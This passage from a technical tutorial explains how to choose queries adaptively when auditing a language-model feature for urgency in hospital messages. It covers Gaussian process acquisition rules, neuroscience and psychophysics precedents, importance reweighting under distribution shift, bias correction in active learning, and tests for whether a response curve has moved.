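Suppose she has tested some messages and recorded their activations $y$, which vary around $f$ with a variance of $\sigma^2$ because of nuisance variation. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior at any other $x$ is normal, with mean and variance

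$$m(x) = k_x^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad v(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_x.$$

Here $K$ holds the covariances among the tested messages, and $k_x$ holds their covariances with $x$.

With $s^2 = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and a length scale of 2 points for urgency, observing an activation of 2 on a single message of urgency 6 raises the expected activation of an otherwise identical message of urgency 7 from 0 to 1.41 and lowers its variance from 1 to 0.38. For a message of urgency 10, the expected activation rises only to 0.22 and the variance falls only to 0.99, so she knows almost as little about it as before.

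The formula for $v(x)$ doesn't contain $y$, so if the kernel is fixed, the auditor can work out before she has any results which inputs will be the most uncertain. A rule that always tests the most uncertain input therefore isn't really adaptive unless she re-estimates the length scales as results come in. With yes-or-no results, the variance does depend on the answers, but the software has to approximate because the formulas are no longer exact.

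### Acquisition rules and what they look for

An acquisition rule turns the mean and variance at each candidate input into a score, and the auditor tests the input with the highest score. Suppose she records only whether the feature fires, and measures $f$ in standard deviations of the nuisance variation, so that the feature fires with probability $\Phi(f)$. She has three candidates. Message A is a borderline case in a familiar style. Message B is a mild complaint from the web form, which she has hardly tested. Message C is a life-threatening emergency in an unusually long message.

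| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of $f$ | 0 | −2 | 5 |
| Variance of $f$ | 0.36 | 1.96 | 4 |
| Chance of firing | 50% | 12% | 99% |
| BALD score, in bits | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Straddle score | 1.18 | 0.74 | −1.08 |

If she wants the input where $f$ is most uncertain, she picks C. She also picks C if she wants the strongest response, since it has the highest mean. But the feature is almost certain to fire on C, so she would learn very little from seeing it fire.

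BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) is the expected information gain about $f$ from one result. It is high when each plausible surface gives a confident prediction but the predictions conflict. It selects B, where the feature is probably silent but could well fire reliably. If she recorded the activation itself, the expected gain would be $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+v/\sigma^2)$, so BALD would rank the candidates by their variance and select C.

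The straddle rule is for an auditor who wants to know where the boundary of the firing region lies. Its score is

$$1.96\sqrt{v(x)} - |m(x)|,$$

which is positive when the 95% interval for $f$ includes the firing level. She is already sure on which side of the boundary C lies, so its score is negative. A has the highest score because its mean is right at the boundary.

The straddle rule scores each candidate in isolation, while a look-ahead rule scores it by how the result would change the whole map. The auditor has a 50% chance of putting A on the wrong side of the boundary, but only an 8% chance for B. Suppose the inbox contains 40 messages much like A and 2,000 much like B. She can then expect about 20 errors in the first group and about 160 in the second. One query won't remove all of them, but there are more to remove around B, so a look-ahead rule may well select B.

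The best choice depends on her goal. To set the alarm, she should run A or B next. To predict the activation across the whole inbox, she should record activations and spread her queries more widely. To prove that some message drives the feature to an activation of 5, she should run C.

### Adaptive experiments on biological neurons

Neuroscientists faced this problem first. They can record from a neuron for only a limited time, but they have an endless choice of images or sounds to present. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* (DiMattina and Zhang, 2013) reviews what they had tried by then.

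A generalized linear model assumes that the neuron's firing rate is $g(b + w \cdot x)$, where $x$ is a list of numbers describing the stimulus, $w$ contains only one weight per dimension, $b$ is a constant, and $g$ is a fixed curve. Its likelihood has no local maxima below the global maximum. Lewi, Butera and Paninski (2009) found a fast way to choose the stimulus with the highest expected information gain about the weights. They approximated the posterior by a normal distribution, so the computation needed to choose a stimulus grows only with the square of the number of dimensions. In simulations, the variance of the estimates approached the theoretical minimum, and the method also worked when the weights drifted during the experiment.

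The same group later applied the method to auditory neurons of birds listening to song. DiMattina and Zhang report that the chosen stimuli gave accurate estimates with far fewer samples. But at the time of the review, nobody had used the procedure during a live recording.

Most neurons, and probably most features, are not this simple. If the response depends on several stages, random stimuli may fail altogether rather than just be inefficient. The review illustrates this with a small simulated network in which one unit inhibits another. Random stimuli drove the output unit over only a small part of its range, where many combinations of weights predicted nearly the same responses, so the estimates scattered along a curve of equally good answers. Stimuli chosen for their information drove the unit over its full range, and the estimates matched the true values. An auditor could have the same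 difficulty if nearly all her messages produced weak activations.

The review also describes a way to check the additivity assumption. DiMattina and Zhang simulated a neuron that added two inputs, and asked whether an experimenter could tell it apart from one that multiplied them. When they chose stimuli to estimate each model as well as possible, a standard statistical criterion favoured the correct model only about half the time. They then added 500 stimuli chosen to separate the models, and the criterion favoured the correct one in 24 of 25 runs. Adding 500 random stimuli instead brought no improvement, and adding more stimuli chosen for estimation helped only moderately.

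If the noise is normal, the best stimulus for distinguishing two models is the one that maximizes $[f_1(x)-f_2(x)]^2$. Suppose an additive model and an interaction model of the urgency feature both predict an activation of 6 for urgent notes with clinical vocabulary. For urgent messages in plain words, the additive model predicts 3 and the interaction model predicts 0. The auditor should test urgent messages in plain words, even if she thinks she has already covered urgency and vocabulary separately.

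Other researchers have mapped boundaries directly by looking for stimuli that all produce the same response. The shape of the resulting contour shows how the neuron combines its inputs. In locust hearing cells, the contours for mixtures of two or three tones were ellipses, which is consistent with a cell that adds up the energy of the tones. In a study of colour-sensitive cells in the visual cortex, half had flat contours, as expected if they simply add up signals from the eye's three types of cone, and the other half had curved contours, some of them cup-shaped. For the urgency feature, a straight, sloping boundary on a plot of urgency against clinical vocabulary would mean that more of one can make up for less of the other. A right-angled corner would mean that the feature needs enough of both. According to the review, researchers had used this method successfully only with two or three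 dimensions.

### A preferred input is not a response function

A lot of work on neurons instead aims to find the stimulus that makes a cell fire most. Some researchers make small random changes to a stimulus and keep moving in the direction that increases firing. Others use a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the most effective stimuli over several generations. Most three-dimensional shapes have no effect on a given neuron, but genetic algorithms found effective ones and gave consistent results over repeated runs.

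An experimenter who knows a neuron's preferred stimulus may still know little about how the neuron responds to other stimuli. Doruk and Zhang (2016), in *Adaptive stimulus design for dynamic recurrent neural network models*, use a bell-shaped response curve to explain why. An experimenter should measure the curve's height with stimuli near the likely peak, its width with stimuli where the curve is steepest, and its baseline with stimuli that hardly drive the neuron. A search for the strongest response puts most of its later queries near the peak, so it measures the height well but the width and baseline poorly.

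The search can also mislead an experimenter about which properties matter. If a neuron responds to one property but not another, its best stimuli form a ridge rather than a peak. The search ends at one point on the ridge, and that point doesn't show that the second property could have had any value. For the urgency feature, the search might return a long message about chest pain from the web form, even though neither the length nor the web form made any difference.

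Feature visualization has the same limitations. Researchers find a network unit's preferred input by adjusting an image step by step until it activates the unit as strongly as possible. Similar searches exist for text. Two features, one that starts firing at urgency 4 and one that starts at urgency 9, could have the same visualization but would work very differently as alarms.

The closest precedent for an auditor with a large collection of texts is *Adaptive stimulus selection for optimizing neural population responses* (Cowley, Williamson and colleagues, 2017), which had the related aim of finding images that produce strong and varied responses. The researchers recorded from 87 to 96 neural units at a time in V4, a region of a monkey's visual cortex, and chose images from a pool of about 10,000 natural ones. To predict the response to an image they hadn't shown yet, they described every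 image by the activations of 500 units in GoogLeNet, an artificial network for classifying images, and assumed that images with similar activations would produce similar responses in the brain. After each trial, their method predicted how strong the response to every remaining image would be and how much it would differ from earlier responses. It then selected the image with the highest sum of these two predictions.

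Over seven sessions, the selected images produced mean responses 19.5% higher than random images did. The responses also varied more along the five main dimensions of the neurons' joint activity, though less along some minor ones. The team had first tested the method on 200 units of ResNet, an artificial network that classifies images, where the improvement was 15.5%. In that test, selecting images for all units together gave stronger and more varied responses than selecting them for 50 units in turn. This is encouraging for an auditor with many features to study, since one forward pass gives the activations of all of them.

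The predictions didn't have to be very accurate. For every layer of GoogLeNet, the correlation between the predicted and actual scores of images was below 0.25, whereas responses recorded from the same brain area on another day predicted those scores with a correlation of about 0.5. When Cowley and colleagues shuffled a set of recorded responses so that they were unrelated to the images, the method did no worse than random selection.

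The 19.5% does not measure how much the researchers learned about the neurons. A later project from the same line of work aimed to learn the response function itself. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) alternated between collecting responses from V4 and training a network to predict them, producing a model that predicts responses to arbitrary images. This second approach is the better one for an auditor who wants to know where an alarm starts.

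### Methods from human perception

QUEST+ can handle only about four dimensions. *Adaptive experiments in high-dimensional feature spaces* (Turon, Reining and colleagues, 2026) replaces its grid of possible curves with a particle filter, which keeps a limited set of plausible parameter values and updates it after each answer. The resulting method, HOPE, can choose a stimulus in under a second with up to 50 dimensions. When people sorted faces that varied in 18 ways, HOPE needed at most half as many trials as uniform sampling to reach the same certainty about the parameters. However, the experimenter still has to specify the form of the psychometric function, and if that form is wrong, certainty about its parameters is of little use.

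Other methods don't require a fixed form. Owen and colleagues (2021) developed Gaussian process methods for human perception, available in the software AEPsych. Bruin, Kosinka and Tursun (2024), in *NEST*, instead used a small neural network to predict the response. After each trial, they retrained it and selected the next stimulus with a score that combines four considerations:

- how steep the predicted surface is at that point
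- how far the point is from earlier queries
- how uncertain the network is there
- how much either answer would change the network's predictions elsewhere

They also kept some random trials, starting at 50% and falling to 5%.

One experiment measured how well six people could see striped patterns that varied in contrast, fineness and distance from the centre of vision. It took about 354 trials per person, and the results broadly agreed with an established model. In another, five people judged flickering patterns that varied in five dimensions. This took about 731 trials and 60 to 80 minutes per person. An earlier study of the same question had used about 5,000 trials and four hours per person, even though it tested only three values in each dimension. As a rough guide for an auditor, a nurse who scores one message a minute would take about 12 hours to score 731 messages.

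Bruin and colleagues also simulated observers with up to eight dimensions and compared their method with Gaussian processes that used the acquisition rules above. On one two-dimensional surface, BALD had about a quarter less overall error than a level-set rule, but the level-set rule scored about a quarter better at locating the threshold. A six-dimensional surface showed the same pattern with smaller differences. In eight dimensions, a look-ahead rule did better than both BALD and the level-set rule on overall error and on locating the threshold.

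The choice of model could matter even more than the choice of rule. On a four-dimensional surface where the high responses filled a box, the team tried several kernels with the rule that seeks the greatest uncertainty. The error was 58 with a monotonic kernel and 130 with a "linear-additive" one. On the six-dimensional surface, the neural network with randomly spread queries had an error of 263, while the best Gaussian process with adaptive queries had 284. Adding NEST's own selection rule lowered the network's error only to 247. (These errors are totals over a whole run, so they are comparable only within one surface.)

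The comparison somewhat favours NEST, because the team tuned the weights in NEST's rule on five of the test surfaces, including these two-, four- and six-dimensional ones. On the eight-dimensional surface, which wasn't one of the five, the look-ahead Gaussian processes had a lower error over the run as a whole, although NEST's error was lower by the end.

Rules based on uncertainty, like rules that keep away from earlier queries, tend to choose points at the edges of the input space. Those points have few neighbours, so the model is always unsure about them. Bruin and colleagues saw this in their early experiments, and it got worse with more dimensions, so they added the look-ahead part of the score. For an auditor, the edges are oddities such as a 3,000-word message about a trivial complaint. She can avoid wasting queries on them by restricting the candidates to messages that patients might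 plausibly write.

### Choosing several inputs at once

A network can process hundreds of inputs at once, and the nurse also prefers to work in batches, so the auditor has to choose several inputs before she sees any of their results. The simplest way to choose a batch of 20 is to take the 20 inputs with the highest scores, but these are often near-copies of each other because similar messages have similar scores.

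Suppose two messages each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, while a third, unrelated message has a variance of 0.7. The noise variance is 0.25. Testing the first and third messages has an expected gain of 2.12 bits, compared with 1.70 bits for the first two, even though the first two have the highest individual scores. Testing the first message reduces the variance of the second to 0.28, so testing the second would then add little information.

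She can fix this by building the batch one message at a time. She picks the message with the highest score, updates the variances as if she had already tested it, and repeats. With recorded activations, she can do this exactly, because the variances don't depend on the results. A standard theorem guarantees that the finished batch has at least 63% of the expected gain of the best batch of that size. With yes-or-no results, she has to average over the possible results.

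Larger batches take fewer rounds but more queries. In the noiseless example with 16 possible cut-offs for rudeness, halving takes four queries in four rounds. If the auditor tests three levels at a time, starting with 4, 8 and 12, she needs six queries in two rounds. If she has to test everything in one round, she needs 15. When each query takes only a forward pass, 15 queries in one round is clearly the best option. When each query takes a nurse's time, moderate batches, such as three sessions of 20 messages, are usually a reasonable compromise.

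### Real texts and newly written ones

The auditor can choose messages from a pool of real ones or have new ones written. Real messages have the same kind of wording, spelling and layout as those the feature will be used on. With a pool, she can also score every candidate and pick the best. Cowley and colleagues compared all their roughly 10,000 images before each trial. They believe the pool also protected them from overfitting, because no two images in it differed by only a few pixels.

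A computer can measure the length and vocabulary of every message in a pool, but the messages don't come with urgency scores. The auditor can have a language model roughly score every message for urgency, use those scores to choose which messages the nurse will score, and then fit the response surface to the nurse's scores. She should not choose messages by their activations unless she later corrects for that selection. If the nurse scored only messages on which the feature fired, the firing rate would appear to be 100% at every level of urgency.

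The pool may also lack the combinations she needs most. Suppose 5% of 50,000 messages are urgent and 2% contain a lot of clinical vocabulary. If the two properties were independent, about 50 messages would have both. But patients in an emergency rarely write in clinical terms, so the pool may contain only two or three such messages, or none. Without them, she can't tell an additive feature from one that responds only when both properties are present.

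A person or a language model then has to write the missing messages. A language model can produce many more, but it adds some risks. Either way, a new message often differs from what the auditor requested. For example, making a routine message urgent may also make it shorter and more emotional. The nurse should therefore score new messages without knowing their intended urgency, and the auditor should remeasure their other properties and use the measured values in the model.

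She should also have a few messages written for combinations that the pool already covers. If the feature responds differently to these than to real messages with the same properties, then whether a message is real or written affects the response, and she can add that property to the model. New messages take longer to prepare, so it makes sense to order them only for plausible combinations that have a high acquisition score and no suitable message in the pool.

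## Choosing queries for the shifted inputs rather than the original ones

Suppose the auditor's pool includes discharge summaries full of abbreviations. Her model's predictions of the response surface are very uncertain there, so a rule such as BALD will keep choosing these summaries, although no patient will ever write one. To learn about patients' messages, she has to build the target distribution into her choice of queries or into her analysis. How she does this depends on whether she has notes the nurse has already scored, messages the nurse could score, or only a rough idea of what patients write.

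### Reweighting notes that the nurse has already scored

Privacy rules may keep the auditor from using the patients' messages at all. If the hospital can at least tell her how common each kind of message is, she can reweight her notes. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the feature fired on note $i$ and 0 if it didn't, and let $w_i = Q(x_i)/P(x_i)$ be the ratio of that kind's share of the messages to its share of the notes. Her estimate of the firing rate on the messages is

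$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

With many notes, the variance of this estimate is about

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_P\left[w^2 (y-\mu)^2\right] = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_Q\left[w\,(y-\mu)^2\right] \le \frac{c}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}_Q(y).$$

The first step holds because multiplying by $w$ turns an average over the notes into an average over the messages, and the second because no weight exceeds $c$. The right-hand side is the variance she would get from $n/c$ random messages, so her $n$ notes have an effective sample size of at least about $n/c$. With $c = 3$, 300 notes are worth at least 100 messages. In the worst case, the patients write only about kinds of case that make up a third of the notes, and the other 200 notes have a weight of zero.

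Most shifts are less severe than that. In the earlier example with three bands of urgency, the notes split 50:30:20 and the messages 80:15:5. A standard formula for the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, gives 219 for 300 such notes. But it assumes that results vary equally in all three bands, whereas the feature fired on 1%, 50% and 98% of texts in them. Once the auditor allows for this, the 300 notes give as precise an estimate as about 490 random messages, because the notes contain twice the share of borderline cases, whose results she can't predict.

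The weights correct only for the attributes she used to calculate them. If patients' first-person style also lowers the activation, 10,000 reweighted notes will give her a wrong answer with a very small standard error. Adding attributes to the weights helps but makes the ratios larger. Three independent attributes with ratios of up to 3 each can give a combined ratio of 27, and 300 notes might then give only as much precision as 11 messages. Reweighting is therefore a good choice when she knows which few attributes matter and the notes cover all their combinations.

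### Sampling unequally on purpose

The notes did so well in that example because they happened to contain many borderline cases. An auditor who can have new texts scored can do this deliberately by sampling some kinds of text more often than they occur and correcting for the oversampling afterwards.

In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues used this method to check descriptions of neurons in image models. They score a description by the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across 50,000 images. Having people label all 50,000 images for one description of one neuron would cost about $600.

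A small random sample is a poor substitute because many concepts are rare. If 0.5% of the images show the concept, the probability that 100 random images include no positive examples is $0.995^{100}$, or 61%, in which case the correlation can't be calculated.

The correlation is the average of $h(x) = \bar a(x)\,\bar c(x)$, where $\bar a$ is the activation and $\bar c$ the concept label, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An experimenter who draws images from a density $q$ instead of the original $p$ can correct for this by multiplying each $h(x)$ by the importance weight $p(x)/q(x)$. The variance of one weighted term is

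$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\left(\frac{h\,p}{q}\right)^2\right] - \left(\mathbb{E}_p[h]\right)^2.$$

Only the first part depends on $q$. Since the average of a square is at least the square of the average, that part can't be smaller than $(\mathbb{E}_p|h|)^2$, and it equals this minimum when

$$q^*(x) \propto |h(x)|\,p(x).$$

The best sample therefore includes each image in proportion to the size of its contribution to the correlation.

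This formula requires labels that the researchers have not yet collected, so they use guesses from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Processing all the images takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card. They then draw 80% of the sample from the resulting density and 20% uniformly, so no image can have a weight above 5, even if SigLIP has badly misjudged it. Sampling this way reduced the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13.

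The crowd workers who rated the images were wrong about 23% of the time. With three raters and a majority vote, 13% of images would still get the wrong label. In a random sample where 0.5% of images show the concept, about 31 images would be wrongly labeled as showing it for every one correctly labeled as showing it. Oikarinen and colleagues instead calculate the probability that the concept is present, given the ratings. If an image has a 5% prior chance of showing the concept, that probability is only 15% when two of three raters say it is present, and 66% when all three do. SigLIP can supply the prior, and if that prior is 60%, two votes out of three raise it to 83%. Combining the ratings this way cut the number needed per image by a factor of about 3.

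Together, the two techniques made the evaluation about 40 times cheaper. The main study covered 1,000 neuron-description pairs, with 180 images and three raters per image, and cost $2,160. The team estimates that a study with uniform sampling and majority votes would have cost about $90,000.

The saving from unequal sampling depends on how good the low-compute model is. A supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* groups 2,048 neurons by SigLIP's AUC, the probability that SigLIP ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it (0.5 is chance).

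| SigLIP's AUC | Below 0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–0.95 | 0.95–0.99 | Above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 217 | 209 | 204 | 359 | 1,059 |
| Error with 180 uniform images | 27% | 41% | 45% | 51% | 68% |
| Error with 180 guided images | 27% | 35% | 30% | 21% | 9% |

When SigLIP's predictions were close to chance, using it as a guide brought almost no benefit but did no harm. Sampling by activation alone, without a guide model, worked best with the square of the rescaled activation. This version clearly beat uniform sampling, though it did not match SigLIP's guidance. It needs no extra model runs, since the auditor already has the activations.

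Using a model such as SigLIP to supply priors is riskier than using it to choose which images people rate. For neurons in a vision transformer, the average correlation of the best-scoring descriptions was 0.10 when every image had the same prior and 0.25 when SigLIP supplied the priors. The method that produced those descriptions also used SigLIP, so part of the increase may come from using the same model in both steps. Using SigLIP only to choose the images avoids this problem because the weights correct for the choice.

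Oikarinen and colleagues drew conclusions about the same collection of images they sampled from, so using their method under a shift extends it. If the nurse can score patients' messages, the auditor can treat those messages as the collection and proceed as they did. If she can only sample notes, the weight becomes $Q(x)/q(x)$ and the best density is proportional to $|h(x)|\,Q(x)$. The earlier condition still applies, since no weight can make up for kinds of message that the notes lack.

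The method can help the auditor look for missed emergencies. Suppose the feature does not activate on 40,000 messages, and a language model flags 2,000 of these as possibly urgent, of which the nurse would confirm 400. If the language model has missed only 20 urgent messages among the other 38,000, then 200 scores split optimally between flagged and unflagged messages estimate the number of urgent messages as precisely as about 1,200 random ones. If it has missed 190, the best split is only as precise as about 380 random scores. The auditor may not be able to tell from the nurse's scores which is the case. The best split in the first case has the nurse score about 104 unflagged messages. If none of these is urgent, there could still be nearly 1,100 urgent messages among the 38,000, at 95% confidence.

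### Averages over adaptively chosen inputs

The crowdsourced study drew its images from a density fixed in advance. An adaptive auditor instead changes her sampling after every result and never scores the same message twice, so a plain average over the messages she chose will be wrong. If she mostly tests borderline messages, for example, the feature will seem to disagree with the nurse far more often than it does across the inbox.

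Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived the weights that correct this. Let $N$ be the number of messages in the pool and $M$ the number that the nurse will score. If the auditor picked the $m$-th message with probability $q_m$ from those still left, its weight is

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right).$$

The average of $v_m y_m$ is an unbiased estimate of the average over the pool's distribution, as long as every remaining message always has some chance of being chosen. Ordinary importance weights give a biased estimate when each choice removes a message from the pool. If she picks uniformly at random, or scores the whole pool, all the weights are 1. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $M = 100$, the first message she chooses has a weight of 0.40 if it was three times as likely as average to be chosen, and 4.60 if it was a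 fifth as likely.

A rule that always picks the message with the highest score breaks the condition, because every other message has no chance of being picked. If she never tests some group of messages, her estimate leaves out that group's contribution. For example, if very long messages make up 2% of the inbox and the feature is wrong on half of them, never testing one will make her estimated error rate 1 percentage point too low.

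Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to adapt such a rule. She could pick a random message some of the time, say 20%, and the highest-scoring one otherwise. Or she could draw every message at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores. Both remove the bias, but the second is usually much better for estimating an average. With 100 queries from a pool of 1,000, the first approach gives about 96% of the total weight to the 20 or so random messages, so her estimate is about as noisy as one from 20 random messages.

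The best messages for estimating an error rate also differ from the best ones for learning a response curve. By the formula for $q^*$, she should sample each message in proportion to the error she expects on it. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) develops rules of this kind for choosing which test examples to label, and shows how to remove the bias and reduce the variance at the same time. According to *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022), such methods usually assume that labelling accounts for most of the cost, as it does here.

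Another approach, called active statistical inference, uses the cheap model's predictions for the whole inbox and the nurse's scores to correct them. If $f(x_i)$ is the prediction for message $i$ and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the nurse scores it, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[f(x_i) + \frac{s_i}{\pi_i}\,\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)\right],$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if she scored it and 0 otherwise. On average, the second term cancels the model's errors, however bad its predictions are. For instance, suppose a language model calls 6% of all messages urgent. The nurse scores 500 random ones and finds that it wrongly called 8 urgent and missed 3. The corrected estimate is $6\% - 5/500 = 5\%$, with a standard error of 0.66 percentage points. To do as well without the language model, the nurse would have to score about 1,080 messages. The auditor can improve on this by having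 the nurse score a message more often where the model is more likely to be wrong.

She doesn't need any of these corrections if her response curve has the right shape, because the curve gives the firing probability at each urgency level regardless of how often she tested that level. If the shape is wrong, the weights make the curve fit more closely at the levels most common among the messages, which is usually what she wants. Farquhar and colleagues found that weighting improved linear regression, where each result affects the whole fitted line, but could make neural networks worse. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) describes their explanation that a flexible network overfits, which makes its error look smaller than it is, while choosing difficult examples makes the error look larger. The two biases partly cancel, so correcting only one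 may not help.

### Scoring a query by what it teaches about the target

Weights correct an average after the auditor has chosen her queries. To predict how the feature will respond to individual messages, she can include the target distribution in the acquisition rule.

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, do this with the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. For a candidate input $x$ with result $y$, it is the average fall in uncertainty about the result $y_*$ at a random target input $x_*$:

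$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_* \sim Q}\left[H(y_* \mid x_*) - \mathbb{E}_y\,H(y_* \mid x_*, x, y)\right].$$

A small example shows how much this can change the choice. The auditor doesn't know how much clinical abbreviations and first-person wording each add to the activation. Her prior variances for these two effects are 4 and 1, and she can measure either one with a noise variance of 1. A query on abbreviations gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+4) = 1.16$ bits of information, and a query on first-person wording gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+1) = 0.5$ bits. An auditor who counts all information equally will therefore test the abbreviations, even though patients never use them.

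The query on abbreviations does not help predict the response to patients' messages. A result for first-person wording and a future result for a patient's message each have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is one half. The predictive gain from the first-person query is then $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\tfrac{1}{4}) = 0.21$ bits. This is less than 0.5 bits because the result for a patient's message includes its own noise, which earlier queries cannot help predict.

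The mismatch can be arbitrarily large. Bickford Smith and colleagues describe a Gaussian process meant for predictions at inputs between 0 and 1. As the experimenter adds queries and spreads them further from that interval, the information about the whole function grows without limit while the information about the predictions goes to zero.

In a simulation with a budget of 50 labels and 100,000 candidates, BALD did far worse than random selection, while EPIG did well. BALD also got worse as the pool grew, because a bigger pool contains more unusual inputs. In another test, the task was to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG's advantage over BALD was larger in this test than when the task involved all ten digits. Across three other datasets and two types of model, EPIG matched or beat BALD.

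The nurse doesn't have to score any of the target messages. The auditor needs a sample of them to calculate EPIG, but she can take all her queries from the notes. This is useful if the hospital's software may process the messages but no one may read them. If the auditor knows only the proportions of urgent and routine messages, she can approximate the target sample by drawing urgent and routine notes in the same proportions, provided that urgent notes resemble urgent messages.

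Some notes that don't look like a patient's message are still useful, so EPIG doesn't discard them all, although doing so would be simpler. For example, a clinician's transcript of a phone call is formatted differently from a message but contains the patient's own words. EPIG selects such a note if its result helps predict the results for messages.

EPIG's choices depend on the model being right about which results help predict which others. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes that EPIG becomes a simple reduction in entropy in a Gaussian process with normal noise. With the kernel from the earlier example, before any other results are in, a note at urgency 6 gives 0.50 bits of information about an otherwise identical message at urgency 7, but only 0.01 bits about one at urgency 10. A length scale that is too long makes distant notes look informative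 about messages when they aren't, and EPIG does not reward queries for improving the length scales. The auditor should therefore have the nurse score at least some real messages, if possible, and check how well the model predicted them.

The auditor can also use a pretrained network instead of specifying a model herself. *When, Where, How*, published in November 2026, calculates the predictive gain with a tabular foundation model, a network that predicts missing labels in a table from the labelled rows it receives as input. The method adds the candidate row to the input with each possible label in turn and measures how much the predictions for target rows change. The score is zero exactly when no possible label would change them. The auditor could give each message a row, with columns for urgency, length and format. She wouldn't have to choose a kernel, but she would have to trust that the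 network's predictions suit this kind of data.

MacKay proposed an early version of EPIG in 1992, as *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) points out. His version averages over a fixed list of inputs rather than a distribution. Choosing queries for the sake of a fixed list is called transductive design, and it fits an auditor who has a particular batch of messages to process and doesn't care about any others. She can also do it with Fisher information, by choosing queries that minimise

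$$\mathrm{trace}\left(M^{-1} I_Q\right),$$

where $I_Q$ is the average information matrix over the target inputs and $M$ is the total information so far, including the prior. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) connects EPIG to an existing method based on Fisher information. In the example with two unknowns, the trace starts at 1. A query on abbreviations leaves it there, and a query on first-person wording halves it.

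### Testing whether the curve has moved

An auditor with a good response curve for clinicians' notes may not need a new one for patients' messages. She can first test whether the old curve still holds, which may take far fewer queries than estimating a new one.

Audiologists face the same question when a patient returns for a second hearing test. *Accelerating Psychometric Screening Tests With Bayesian Active Differential Selection* (Larsen, Malkomes and Barbour, 2020) compares two explanations of the new answers. Either the patient's hearing is the same as before, or the answers come from a different curve whose correlation with the old one is unknown. The method plays the tone whose answer has the highest expected information gain about which explanation is right.

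Larsen and colleagues tested this method on simulated patients in seven categories, from normal hearing to profound loss, using more than a million real records to simulate their hearing. Each patient had a first exam of 50 tones. The researchers then counted how many new tones it took to reach odds of 100 to 1 for the correct explanation, assuming both explanations were equally likely at the start. The average was fewer than six. Neighbouring categories were the hardest to tell apart, and one such pair took an average of 16. In the three comparisons they plotted, the method beat BALD, uncertainty sampling and random tones. They did not test it on real patients.

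For the urgency feature, suppose the threshold on notes is 6, with a $k$ of 1.5, and the auditor wants to know whether it is still 6 on patients' messages or has risen to 7. She should test messages at 6.5, halfway between the two. The feature would fire on 68% of them if the threshold were still 6 and on 32% if it were 7. Each result changes the odds by a factor of 2.1, so she reaches 100 to 1 once seven more results favour one threshold than the other. This takes about 20 messages. To test for a threshold of 8 instead, she would need only about 6 messages, at level 7. But estimating the new threshold with a standard error of 0.13 points takes 100 messages, even if she knows the slope.

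This works only if one of the explanations is roughly right. If the threshold has moved to 6.5, the feature fires on half of the messages at that level, and the odds drift at random until, after 49 messages on average, they reach at least 100 to 1 for one of two wrong answers. She also can't learn anything useful from messages at 6.5 about whether the feature has begun to miss clear emergencies. She should therefore allow for other thresholds, slopes and lapse rates in the second explanation, as Larsen and colleagues did with their flexible alternative, and decide beforehand how large a shift matters to the hospital.

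If the evidence favours the old curve, she can combine the new results with the old ones. If it favours a change, she has to measure the curve for messages properly, and the old curve is useful only as a rough prior. Testing for a change first therefore makes most sense when she expects that the curve hasn't changed.

### When the target is a family of shifts

The hospital may not know what patients will write. For example, it might know only that between 10% and 50% of messages will come through the web form. The auditor can then choose the design with the best worst-case result over that range.

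Let $s$ be the share of messages from the web form, and $f$ the share of her $n$ queries that she spends on them. If results are equally variable in both formats, with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of her estimated average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(\frac{s^2}{f} + \frac{(1-s)^2}{1-f}\right).$$

If she knew $s$, she would set $f = s$, and the bracket would be 1. When $s$ is unknown, the bracket is largest at one end of the range, whatever $f$ she chooses. With $f = 0.3$, it is 1.19 at both ends, and any other $f$ makes it larger at one of them. So she needs at most 19% more queries than if she knew the share. If all shares from 10% to 50% are equally likely, the average increase is 6%.

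She needs more queries as the family gets wider. If the share could be anything from 0 to 100%, she has to split her queries evenly, and in the worst case she needs twice as many as if she had known the share. With eight formats and no idea of the mix, she may need eight times as many, because the messages could all have the same format. But if no format is more than three times as common among the messages as among the notes, she can score random notes and reweight them when the hospital learns the mix. By the bound on effective sample size, this takes at most about three times as many queries, however many formats there are.

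As with response curves, a worst-case design can use many queries on an improbable extreme. If the hospital has a reasonable forecast, the auditor can instead minimise the average variance over that forecast. She might still reserve a minimum number of queries for each format in case the forecast is wrong.

More queries can't remove the uncertainty about the mix of formats. In the earlier example, the feature's firing rate at urgency 7 was 86% or 70%, depending on how many patients used the form. Even if she knew the rate for each format exactly, she would have to report that whole range until the hospital found out how many patients use the form.

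## Using language models to propose the next test

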